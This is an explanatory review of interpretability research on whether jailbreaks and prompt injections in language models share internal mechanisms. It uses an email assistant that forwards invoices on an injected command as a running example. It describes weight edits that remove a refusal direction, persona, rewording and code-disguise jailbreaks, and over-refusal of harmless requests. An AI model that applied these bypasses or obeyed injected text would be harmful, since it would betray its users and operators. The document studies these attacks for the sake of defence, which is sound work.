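# Do content-safety failures and security failures in language models share mechanisms?

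## What are the two failures, and what would it mean for them to share a mechanism?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Companies offer these models mainly as chat assistants, which answer questions, and as agents, which can also read files, browse the web, run commands or send email on a person's behalf through software around the model. A chat assistant can fail by giving a user something its developer trained it to withhold, such as directions for making a weapon. An agent can fail by carrying out a command that a stranger has hidden in a web page or an email.

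It is unsettled whether content-safety failures and security failures are one problem or two, and OpenAI has given both answers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, puts harmful instructions from a user in one risk category and being misled by a third party in another, along with misunderstandings such as deleting every file when the user wanted a tidier desktop. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) groups requests for disallowed content with hidden commands and gives them "the same root cause", which is that the model may follow the wrong instruction. These statements don't necessarily contradict each other, because "following the wrong instruction" describes a model's behavior, and two different faults inside the model could produce that behavior.

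### One stream of text

Before a model can process a conversation, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and arranges them in a single sequence. That sequence includes the operator's standing instructions, the user's question, any web page just fetched, and the model's own earlier reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that this sequence is the model's only input.

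Labels called roles divide the stream of text. Special markers show where each stretch begins and ends, and whether it came from the system (the company or operator that set the model up), the user, the assistant (the model's own replies), the model's private reasoning, or a tool. The application adds these labels, so the author of an email can't choose them. When a hidden command hijacks an agent, the text is usually labeled correctly as tool output, but the model treats it as an order anyway.

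The markers are only more tokens, though. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) stresses that no cryptographic barrier separates instructions from data within the stream, so the model settles conflicts between them by learned habit rather than a hard rule. An ordinary computer can mark a region of memory as data so that the processor won't run it as code, but a standard language model has no equivalent safeguard.

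Agents run a language model in a loop. As OpenAI describes it, a message near the start of the conversation lists the available tools and the syntax for each. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which is a message addressed to the tool by name with details such as the recipient and body of an email. The application runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation under the tool label, and runs the model again, repeating this until the model marks its turn as finished. The model only writes structured text, and other software acts on it. Each result becomes part of the model's input for its next action, so text written by a stranger can affect whether an email is sent and what it says.

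### What training adds

A model trained only to predict text won't necessarily answer a question, let alone refuse a request. Ye and colleagues note that a model without roles, given a simple sum, might continue with another sum. Developers therefore train models further on conversations, and two parts of that training matter here.

Refusal training teaches a model to comply with harmless requests and refuse harmful ones. It works well on plain requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), 13 unmodified open chat models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful requests they were given. Attackers get past the training by rewording the request or, if they have the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), by editing the model.

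The other part is the instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources to determine which instruction the model should follow when two conflict. The Model Spec puts fixed root rules, which only OpenAI writes, first, followed by system messages, developer messages, user messages and default guidelines. Tool output, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages rank below all of these and have "no authority". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, keeps this ranking. To train models to follow it, OpenAI builds short conversations in which a trusted message sets a simple constraint, such as answering only yes or no, and a less trusted message tries to get the model to break it. A script checks the reply, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward.

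Tool output has no authority by default, but users often override this. Someone who asks a coding agent to build a feature expects it to follow the project's README file, which reaches the model as tool output. OpenAI treats this as authority that the user has delegated. The model should ignore tool instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and check with the user when a mistake could do serious damage. A flat rule against following tool instructions would therefore fail, because the model has to work out what the user wanted.

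Refusal can also be described in terms of the hierarchy. Most of OpenAI's prohibitions on dangerous help are root rules, so a user who asks for weapon-making directions is trying to override a higher-ranked instruction. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes both failures this way, with a user overriding the system's instruction to be safe in one and a tool response overriding the user in the other. But the two failures differ in what the model has to do. The bookkeeper's request for a summary and the hidden command to do something else are both in the stream, so the model can compare them. The rule against weapon-making directions need not be in the stream. Models refuse such requests even without a system message, so the rule must be in their weights. *SoK* (2026), a systematic survey of injection attacks, does not count an attack as an injection if the context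 contains no instruction to override, however the attacker words it.

### An email assistant in three cases

Take that bookkeeper, who works at a small firm and uses an email assistant, an agent with tools for searching, reading and sending mail.

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant how to make a nerve agent. If the assistant explains, that is a content-safety failure, meaning the model has produced content, or helped with a task, that its developer trained it to refuse. Clever wording that gets the model to answer is a jailbreak. No impersonation is needed, because the request comes from the person the assistant works for.

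On another day the bookkeeper asks for a summary of the new mail, and one message contains an instruction to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. If the assistant forwards them, that is a security failure, because the model has acted on the wishes of someone with no authority over it, against the interests of its user or operator. The instruction is a prompt injection, which is text from a less trusted source that a model obeys as if it came from a more trusted one. It is indirect because it arrived in material the assistant was reading. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, compare this to what security engineers call the confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate powers on behalf of someone who lacks them.

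Now the bookkeeper tells the assistant to send a former colleague a string of harassing messages. This is a harmful agent request, meaning a harmful task that the user openly asks an agent to carry out with tools. No injected text is involved. Sending the messages would be a content-safety failure like the nerve-agent answer, except that the output is a tool call. Anthropic addresses a similar case in the constitution it has published for its Claude models, writing that Claude should not take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm as part of an agentic task, "even if asked to do so". The harassment request is useful to researchers because it has the same author as the nerve-agent question and the same output format as the forwarded invoices, so comparing all three can show whether a change in behaviour goes with who is asking or with the form of the output.

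Writers disagree over the names, and some also call it injection when a user overrides the operator's rules. Describing content and source separately makes the situations easy to tell apart.

| Request | The user makes it | An incoming email makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Forward last month's invoices to this address | Carry it out | Report it if relevant, do not act on it |
| Send a former colleague harassing messages | Refuse | Do not act on it |

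The instruction to forward the invoices is ordinary work when it comes from the bookkeeper and theft when it comes from the email, even if the wording is identical. A model has to judge authority to get the invoice row right, and it has to judge content to get the user column right. Either judgement is enough to stop the harassment in the bottom right cell, so an experiment that plants obviously vicious commands in emails cannot show which one the model used.

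Siu and colleagues checked how far the invoice problem extends. One of them went through all 45 injection tasks in two standard tests, AgentDojo and WASP. AgentDojo plants commands in the tool outputs of simulated office, banking and travel agents, and WASP does something similar for web agents. For every task, this author found a routine situation in which a real user might ask for the same action. A command to add an outsider as owner of a software project, for example, could be an attack, or the user could be bringing in a new technical lead. Some of these situations are strained. In one, sending $30,000 in instalments of under $10,000 becomes a down payment that has to stay within a daily transfer limit. Scenarios invented by one person also show only that an action could be legitimate, not that it is likely to be. The text of a command is still evidence, but a filter that sees only the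 text cannot be right every time. Siu and colleagues cite 2025 work by Li and colleagues, who found that existing injection detectors did little better than chance on harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks.

The role label does not settle authority either. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) give the example of an email that asks when a company's next model will come out. If the user wants the inbox summarised, the question is data to report. If the user wants the new emails answered, the question also contains an instruction to reply, which may conflict with a system rule against sharing project details. In their formal version, each message has a privilege level, ordered system ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool. Each message also has an instruction part and a data part, which both depend on the whole context. The model should follow every instruction part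 except those that conflict with one of higher privilege.

A model can fail at three steps in this scheme. It can overlook an instruction, resolve a conflict wrongly, or reach the right decision but not carry it out. Kariyappa and Suh sorted failures by reading the models' reasoning traces. On safety conflicts, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly resolved the conflict wrongly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly reached the right decision but did not carry it out. In one example, the reasoning trace included the rule that a secret code must not appear in the reply, but the reply revealed the code while paraphrasing the instructions as pseudocode. Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge that a reasoning trace is an imperfect record of the computation behind it, but their result suggests that even one of the two failures may have several mechanisms.

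Judging content and judging authority are different tasks, but the same mechanism could still perform both. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) argues that even if an agent is secure against jailbreaks, a user may still steer it into doing something harmless in itself but against the operator's instructions. This argument concerns only what each defence has to cover. A model could check content and authority separately, then use both results in a single stage that decides whether to comply. Only evidence from inside the model can show whether it does.

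### The instruments

For each token, a language model keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each layer uses the current vectors to compute an update for each token and adds it to that token's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the resulting vector into a probability for every possible next token.

A vector of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. In that space researchers look for a direction, a fixed vector along which activations (the model's internal values on a given input) differ when some property is present or absent. Arditi and colleagues find one by averaging. They run a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, take the mean vector of each group at a chosen layer and token position, and subtract:

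*r* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The result in their case is the refusal direction, which affects whether the model refuses.

Ablation removes a component or a direction to see what behaviour changes. To ablate *r*, one subtracts from each vector *x* its component along *r*:

*x*′ = *x* − (*r̂* · *x*) *r̂*

where *r̂* is *r* scaled to length one. Everything at right angles to *r* stays as it was. The opposite experiment adds *r* to the vectors on inputs that would not normally produce the behaviour, to see whether the behaviour appears.

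Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) pair a prompt that calls for a weather tool with one that calls for a calculator. They copy the activation vector at the last token from the weather run into the calculator run and check whether the model now picks the weather tool. They can also copy only the part of the vector along a chosen direction.

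A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether a command is an instruction or just part of a document. Probes pick up whatever separates the training examples, including unintended features. Ye and colleagues observe that user text in ordinary conversations has a user label and also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on it cannot distinguish the label from the style. They therefore wrap identical passages of web text in each role label in turn. Yu and colleagues present the same command with and without quotation marks, and reverse the link between quotation marks and role between training and testing. Their probe on Qwen-2.5-7B still had an AUROC of 0.924, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that had only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508.

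Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. It measures outward behaviour and depends heavily on the attempts and the setting. The same Qwen model has a baseline success rate of 84.4% on one of Yu and colleagues' sets of AgentDojo attacks and 34.6% on another. Arditi and colleagues' weight-editing attack on Llama-2 7B succeeded 22.6% of the time with the model's default system prompt and 79.9% without it. A low rate can also reflect incompetence. Siu and colleagues report that WASP found agents that looked safe because they could not finish the attacker's task.

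The probe is the easiest of these instruments to over-interpret. In Yu and colleagues' controlled tests on Qwen, a probe could detect a command's role well before the layers at which changing that role affected the model's choice of tool. Patches along the role direction never flipped the choice at layers 8 to 16, but flipped it in 82 to 98% of cases at layers 18 to 22. Even a successful patch shows only that the decision is sensitive to the edit, and the unedited model may reach its decision in another way.

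Shared location is even weaker evidence of a shared mechanism. Patches had their largest effect at layers 18 to 22 both when the model chose between a weather tool and a calculator and when it either followed or resisted an injected command. This overlap doesn't show that the two behaviours share a mechanism, because the next action takes its final shape in the late layers, so any two behaviours that end in an action are likely to show up there. Yu and colleagues also found that directions that worked against injections from one source did little against injections from another. A direction learned from controlled tool outputs cut the success rate of attacks through those outputs from 85.2% to 15.4%, but barely changed it for attacks through Slack messages and stored memory. If even two kinds of injection don't share a mechanism, effects in the same layers are no reason to expect injections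 and jailbreaks to share one.

### Five things "shared" can mean

People who speak of a shared mechanism may mean any of five things, and a result that supports one can leave the others open.

Sharing a mechanism may mean having a common origin in architecture or training. The usual architectural candidate is that models receive instructions and data in one stream of tokens, with no barrier between them. One could test this by building a model with a real barrier and seeing which failures become rarer. The two failures share this origin if both become rarer, but not if the invoice email stops working while jailbreaks work as before. There is reason to expect straightforward jailbreaks to keep working, since even a perfect barrier would deliver the nerve-agent question to the model correctly labelled as the user's. The barrier might, however, stop jailbreaks that imitate a system message.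 Training could also be a common origin if rewarding models for compliance makes them compliant with everyone, in which case both failures should become more common as that training proceeds.

A narrower claim is that the two failures share an internal representation. The model would encode "a harmful request" and "a command from someone without authority" in the same way, perhaps as a general signal that something is wrong. Researchers can test this by training a probe to detect one and applying it, without retraining, to the other. Accurate detection is evidence for a shared representation, provided wording and format cannot explain it, and a score near 0.5, or chance level, is evidence against it.

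The claim of a common causal component is stronger, because the component must affect both behaviours. Ablating it should change both, and patching it from one run into another should transfer both. If intervening on it changes only one, the claim fails for that component. In practice, a direction can predict a behaviour well but have little effect on it when edited. Yu and colleagues' role direction separated hijacked from resisted AgentDojo runs with an AUROC of 0.835 at layer 24, although they had derived it from quite different prompts. But editing activations along that direction left attack success on a set of Slack attacks near its 34.6% baseline. Using a direction computed from hijacked and resisted Slack runs reduced it to 21.2%.

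Researchers can also test whether the two failures correlate across models, without examining any model's internals. They would need jailbreak and injection success rates for many models. A strong correlation would support a shared mechanism, while models that resist one attack but not the other would be evidence against it. But the rates could correlate without a shared mechanism, because a company that works hard on refusals probably works hard on injections too, and greater capability can push both rates in the same direction. Comparing several versions of one model, or models of matched capability, helps control for these factors.

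The last possibility is a common remedy. To test for one, researchers could train a model only to refuse harmful requests from users, then send it the invoice email. If it now leaves the invoices alone more often, the remedy carries over; otherwise it does not. A model that has learned to refuse anything unusual would also look safer on both counts, so researchers have to check for over-refusal, meaning refusals of legitimate requests, which OpenAI names as the classic shortcut in this kind of training. They also have to set aside remedies that don't change the model. Removing the assistant's ability to send mail would stop both the invoice theft and the harassment, whether or not the two failures share a mechanism.

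### Damage as evidence

A demanding test of the causal claim comes from the study of brain injuries. Suppose damage to one part of the brain impairs speech but spares comprehension. This single dissociation doesn't establish that the two abilities rely on separate mechanisms, because comprehension may just be sturdier and would fail too if the damage were worse. In 1955, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" for the pattern in which damage to one part impairs only one behaviour and damage to another part impairs only the other. This pattern is stronger evidence because a difference in sturdiness cannot easily explain both results.

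For the email assistant, the test would look for two results. With component A ablated, the assistant answers the nerve-agent question but still doesn't follow the instruction in the invoice email. With component B ablated, it follows that instruction and forwards the invoices but still refuses the nerve-agent question. It would be wise to also run both ablations on the bookkeeper's own, legitimate request to forward invoices, since a model that can no longer use its tools will also fail to forward them when the email instructs it to.

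Crossed results of this kind would be good evidence against a single shared component, though not proof of two separate modules. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) tests whether damaged language models develop symptoms like those of aphasia patients. It cites Plaut and Shallice's 1993 finding that graded damage to a small neural network can produce crossed deficits even when the network has no separate modules. The paper uses damage to stress-test behaviour, not to infer what a component normally does. Two pathways may also share an early stage and separate later, in which case only ablations in late layers would show them as separate. A convincing double dissociation therefore has to hold at several strengths of damage and at several depths.

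## What happens inside a model when it refuses a harmful request, or fails to?

When a chat model refuses the bookkeeper's nerve-agent question, the refusal shows up in its activations before it writes the first word. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that they could prevent or cause such refusals by editing activations along a single direction. Later researchers mostly agree that this kind of edit works, but dispute that one direction is the whole mechanism.

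### Switching refusal off and on

The 13 models in the original study came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark where the message ends and the reply begins. Arditi and colleagues computed their difference of averages at each of these tokens and at every layer, which gave them many candidate directions. They tested each direction on 32 more requests of each kind and kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing little else.

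A small example shows what the edits do. Suppose a model kept only three numbers per token instead of several thousand, and the third number recorded the topic. If harmful requests average (4, 5, 3) and harmless ones average (1, 1, 3), then

*r* = (4, 5, 3) − (1, 1, 3) = (3, 4, 0)

This vector has length 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². Scaled to length one, it is *r̂* = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

Now take a harmful request with the vector *x* = (5, 5, 2). Its component along *r̂* is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so ablation subtracts seven times *r̂*:

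*x*′ = (5, 5, 2) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 2)

The component along *r̂* is now zero. A harmless request at (2, 1, 7) has a component of 2, and ablation moves it to (0.8, −0.6, 7). The two vectors now differ only in topic, so later layers can't use them to tell which request was harmful. The opposite edit adds *r* to the harmless request's original vector and gives (5, 5, 7). Its component along *r̂* is 7, the same as the harmful request's before ablation.

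Arditi and colleagues tested whether refusal depends on the direction by removing it at every layer and every token while the models responded to 100 harmful requests. The models refused less often and produced harmful content. To test whether the direction is enough to cause refusal, they added it at one layer while the models responded to 100 harmless requests, and the models refused them. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and used a second model to judge whether the replies to harmful requests were harmful.

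Removing the direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream makes the edit permanent. It has the same effect as ablating the direction while the model runs, and requires no further training.

One result in the original paper suggests that refusal can also work through another mechanism. With the refusal direction edited out of Llama-2 70B, the attack success rate was 62.9% without a system prompt but only 4.4% with the model's default one, which contains explicit safety guidelines. Qwen 72B, whose default system prompt is minimal, showed almost no difference (79.2% and 78.0%). Arditi and colleagues' further analysis suggested that the wording of the prompts doesn't fully explain the difference between the models, and that the two families may respond differently to system-level instructions in general. Llama-2 could still resist harmful requests without its refusal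 direction if a trusted message told it to, which looks more like the effect of following the instruction hierarchy than of refusal training.

### More than one direction

Averaging finds a direction along which two sets of prompts happen to differ. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead searched for directions by their effects on the model's responses. They started with a random vector and gradually adjusted it to lower an error score. The score was high if the model still refused harmful requests with the vector removed, still answered harmless requests with the vector added, or answered harmless requests differently with the vector removed.

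The optimised vectors control refusal at least as well on average as those found by averaging, with fewer side effects. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, Gemma 2 2B scores 55.8 unedited. Removing the averaged direction lowers this to 47.8, and removing the optimised one lowers it to 51.4. The averaged direction therefore partly captures something other than refusal.

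They then searched for sets of basis vectors, at right angles to one another, for which every mixture with non-negative weights also controls refusal. Each such set of mixtures forms a cone, and they found cones with several dimensions. This is compatible with the 2024 result, because if removing any one direction in the cone disables refusal, a researcher who finds only one will still see refusal disappear when it is removed.

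Two directions at right angles may still depend on each other, because removing one at an early layer changes what later layers compute, which can alter activations along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore required that removing one direction leave activations along the other unchanged throughout the network, and they still found several directions that met this stricter condition. They conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. But their search selects directions by the effects of editing them, so it is weaker evidence about which directions an unedited model relies on.

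### Refusing for different reasons

Models also decline requests that have nothing to do with harm, such as questions with missing information or tasks they can't perform. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Six kinds concerned safety or content policy, two concerned the model's limits, two concerned vague or incomplete requests, and one was the mistaken refusal of harmless requests.

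Researchers compare directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the three-number example, the direction (3, 4, 0) and a second direction (4, 0, 3) have a cosine of 12/25, or 0.48. Removing the first direction from a vector that points along the second leaves about 88% of that vector's length. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between the directions for different kinds of refusal were typically 0.4 to 0.6. These directions clearly overlap, but removing one should leave much of another in place.

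The ablation results roughly fit that pattern. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, while the models still refused about 30 to 50% of the requests that called for a refusal on other grounds. Joad and colleagues also pooled refused prompts and tested every direction on the pool. Most single directions turned fewer than 20% of refusals into answers, but a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 69.5 to 87.1%. They take this as evidence of a shared core. Geometry explains part of the result, because an average of several directions is closer to each of them than they are to one another. For example, 11 directions with pairwise cosines of 0.5 would each have a cosine of about 0.74 with their average. In the pooled test, one of the safety directions turned only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals into answers, which is hard to reconcile with the near-disappearance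 of safety refusals in the other test.

Adding the directions produced much more uniform results. Gemma refused at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer, whichever of the 11 directions was added. Only the wording of the refusals varied, with some directions leading to replies about being a machine and others to replies about illegality or danger.

A sparse autoencoder helps explain how the 11 directions can be both alike and different. It is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features, drawn from thousands, that are often easier to interpret. Joad and colleagues found a small set of features active across many kinds of refusal and a long tail of features tied to particular topics or styles. On this account, the 11 directions are different combinations of largely the same features.

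*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controls for topic, because differences in topic could exaggerate the separation between kinds of refusal. It uses 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model can't know, such as a fictional person's phone number, and another asks for something it shouldn't provide, such as a real person's private number. The other two are near-copies of these that the model should answer. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

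Son and colleagues also found that probes trained on safety refusals classified the knowledge prompts with 80 to 86% accuracy, but probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 58 to 63% accurate on the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. In the final layers, the shared direction raised the probability of words like "sorry" and lowered that of words like "sure", while the remaining differences separated words about uncertainty from words about law and privacy. They describe the process as "commit-then-specify" because the model first settles on refusing and then on the grounds for it.

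### Keeping a secret and withholding harmful content

Most research on refusal concerns harmful content. Refusing to reveal the system prompt is closer to a security matter, because it protects the operator's information. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared these two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B. The directions they found for harmful requests and for questions about the model's own instructions had a cosine similarity of 0.252, lower than is typical for pairs among the 11 kinds in the study.

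They then used a sparse autoencoder to switch off, at layer 20, the 250 features most associated with each category:

| Features switched off | Harmful requests refused | System-prompt requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Those for harmful content | 55% | 100% |
| Those for the system prompt | 95% | 35% |

This is the crossed pattern of a double dissociation. Switching off more features strengthened the effect on the intended category and left the other near its starting point. The pattern is less consistent across layers, because at layer 31 switching off the harmful-content features also weakened the model's resistance to questions about its instructions. Khindkar and Povarova still favour two separate circuits over two detectors that feed one shared refusal stage, but this late overlap seems to leave a shared stage possible.

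A bigger problem is that the 35% comes from counting refusal phrases, and most of the lost refusals turned into evasions. When a model graded the answers, formal refusals fell from 65% to 40%, evasions rose from 35% to 50%, and only 10% of answers were neither. The average increase in compliance was small enough that it could be due to chance. The system-prompt features may therefore control how Gemma phrases a refusal more than whether it keeps the secret. Each category also had only 10 to 20 test prompts, so a single answer can change a result by five percentage points.

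In a separate experiment, adding the harmful-content direction to questions about the system prompt made Gemma use more words and phrases about danger and illegality, up from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while it kept refusing. The reverse experiment had a much weaker effect. These results suggest that secrecy and content rules are partly separate inside one small model. However, both kinds of request came openly from the user, and neither experiment involved a command from someone without authority.

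### Detecting harm and deciding to refuse

Refusal involves at least two steps, recognizing that a request is harmful and acting on that recognition. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a different direction for each. They began by observing that models refuse far less without the fixed tokens that follow the user's message. Since the message itself is unchanged, some of the computation behind refusal seems to happen at those tokens.

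Zhao and colleagues studied harmful requests that a model had wrongly accepted and harmless ones that it had wrongly refused, comparing activations at the last token of the user's message with those at the last token before the reply. At the end of the message, the accepted harmful requests had activations resembling those of other harmful requests. Just before the reply, their activations resembled those of harmless requests that the model was about to answer. The activations had shifted from reflecting whether the request was harmful to reflecting whether the model would refuse it. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

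Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse, so refusal rates alone can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues instead described a request to the model and asked whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request such as making a cake, the unedited model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

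A reader commenting on the researchers' post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected to this test. Answering "No" is different from declining to answer, so it is unclear in what sense the refusal direction produces refusal. The researchers replied that its effect may be shallow, and that it mainly makes the model output words of refusal. Their example with a harmful request fits this reading. The unedited model correctly answers "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No", which is the wrong judgement but a word used in refusals.

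Attacks can also suppress a model's refusal without removing its recognition of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal assessment of harm, and that some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the harm signal remained. A filter that uses the harm signal can catch such cases. In their tests on harmful requests that used persuasive arguments, this kind of filter was 75% accurate in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

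A refusal signal may also fail to produce a refusal. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, extracted a direction for a compliant personality and added it to Llama-3.1-8B at layer 20, which cut refusals of harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. This compliance direction is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction (cosine −0.18), so adding it doesn't simply cancel the refusal direction. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 raised refusals only to 2.6%, but adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised them to 65.5%. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes refusal and that the compliant personality blocks its expression in the late layers.

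Removing the compliance direction at layer 20 brought refusals back to 96.8%, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the edit removes what the researchers had just added at that layer. The result at layer 22 is more informative because two layers have used the altered activations by then, and removing the direction still brought refusals back to 85.9%. The intervention was also crude. It made 56% of the replies incoherent or otherwise degraded, and only 42% really complied.

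### Do all jailbreaks work the same way?

A request can therefore get past a model in more than one place, but Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) argue in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that very different jailbreaks share a mechanism. For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the change in activations when they added the jailbreak to a harmful request. In four models that were easy to jailbreak, the vectors for different types had average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66. Subtracting one type's vector also stopped jailbreaks of other types. In Qwen1.5 14B, previously successful attacks worked less than 1% of the time after this subtraction, compared with 61% after subtracting a random vector of the same length.

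Stopping different jailbreaks with the same edit is limited evidence that they share a cause, though. In most of the models, the jailbreak vectors pointed away from the harmfulness direction, so subtracting one strengthens the harmfulness signal, which makes a model refuse. An edit that pushes a model towards refusal will tend to stop attacks however they work. Ball and colleagues tested part of this by removing the harmfulness component from the vectors before subtracting them. In Vicuna 13B, this raised the jailbreaks' average success rate after the edit from 2.3% to 48%, so much of the protection had come from the harmfulness component. In MPT 7B, the rate only rose from 4.5% to 6.6%. The jailbreaks that lowered the harmfulness signal most also weren't the most successful. Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing the signal is a central mechanism but not the only one.

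Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained probes to predict, from the last token of the prompt, whether an attempt would succeed. For methods included in training, accuracy was at least 70% in all five models and over 80% in three. For methods left out of training, accuracy typically averaged below 70% and was often worse than guessing. Mistral's model, which had little safety training, was an exception. Nonlinear probes also guided edits to the model's behaviour better than linear ones did, so a single direction probably misses some of what determines whether a jailbreak succeeds.

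A probe that fails on a new jailbreak may have learned only the superficial form of the old ones, so its failure doesn't establish that the mechanisms are entirely separate. Jailbreaks could share a component, as Ball and colleagues found, and still differ in the features that determine whether a particular attempt works.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, offer the clearest way to reconcile the two. They measured the harm and refusal signals separately for three attacks: one that assigns the model a persona, one that rewords the request, and one that disguises it as computer code. For successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, they found:

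| Attack | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Present | Suppressed | Both strong |
| Rewording | Suppressed | Present | Both strong |
| Code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both moderate |

This evidence supports Ball and colleagues' claim that jailbreaks can suppress a model's internal signal that a request is harmful, and Zhao and colleagues' claim that jailbreaks can also leave that signal intact. Even when the signal is absent before the reply, it returns while the model is writing the harmful answer. By then the model is usually too far into the answer to stop.

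The rewording attack is unusual because it succeeds even when the refusal signal is present. Chua and colleagues took these measurements at layer 27, where the two directions are nearly at right angles, though they are closely aligned at layer 12. A refusal signal at one late layer evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal, even though adding the refusal direction at a well-chosen layer usually causes one.

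Chance in training also affects which jailbreaks work. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested 150 small models with a billion weights each. The models were trained on 25 sets of pretraining data, with three pretraining runs per set and two separate safety-training runs for each pretrained model. The researchers gave every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, and compared which prompts worked on each model.

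Attack success rates per prompt correlated at 0.984 between two models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the order of their safety training examples. Repeating pretraining on the same data lowered the correlation to 0.811, and also changing the data lowered it only slightly further, to 0.779. When only safety training was repeated, the most successful of 91 attack templates stayed the same in 67% of comparisons, but this fell to 27% after a new pretraining run.

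These differences are limited, since a correlation of 0.811 is still high. The most effective tenth of prompts on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run with the same data. Models trained alike share many weaknesses, though some arise by chance in a particular run. Chang and colleagues didn't look inside the models, so it is unknown whether these chance weaknesses affect detecting harm, refusing, or something else.

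### What this means for injected commands

If jailbreaks don't all work the same way, the question of whether prompt injections work "like jailbreaks" is too vague to have one answer. The two have to be compared at a particular step.

Detecting harm is the least promising candidate for a step that content-safety and security failures share. A rewording attack on the nerve-agent question succeeds by suppressing the model's harm signal, but the invoice email may not trigger one in the first place. The signal could still help against injected commands that are harmful in themselves.

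The shared part of refusal is a better candidate. Joad and colleagues and Son and colleagues both found that some of the machinery models use to refuse harmful requests is also active when they decline for other reasons, and lack of authority could be one of those reasons. But resisting an injection often involves no refusal. An assistant that handles the invoice email correctly summarises the inbox, perhaps mentioning that one message contained a suspicious instruction. Nearly all the experiments above examine a model that is about to reply to a user's request, and many measure refusal by counting phrases like "I'm sorry". A direction that produces those phrases may play no part in ignoring a stranger's instruction. It is a separate question whether the direction still affects what a model does when it answers with a tool call.

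A general readiness to comply is the third candidate for a shared mechanism. Zhong and Li's compliant personality suppressed refusal without hiding the harm, and the same readiness could plausibly make a model obey instructions in emails. Ball and colleagues mention the related possibility that, when jailbreaks work despite a high harm signal, training to follow instructions outweighs training to refuse.

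The direct test would be to ablate the refusal direction and see whether the assistant then follows the instructions in the invoice email more often. The test would need several jailbreaks, injections and models, because a persona attack might share a step with the invoice email even if a code attack doesn't. Chang and colleagues' results also suggest repeating the comparison on models from several pretraining runs.

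## What happens inside a model when it obeys a command hidden in data?

When the bookkeeper's assistant opens the invoice email, researchers can usually tell from its activations that the email contains a planted command, even in runs where the assistant goes on to forward the invoices. They have been able to read such signals since 2024. It is harder to find which activations to change to stop the assistant from obeying. Two studies from September and October 2026 looked for them by editing models mid-run. In both, edits had strong effects only in the later layers, well after the relevant information became readable. Neither study tested whether those edits are related to refusal.

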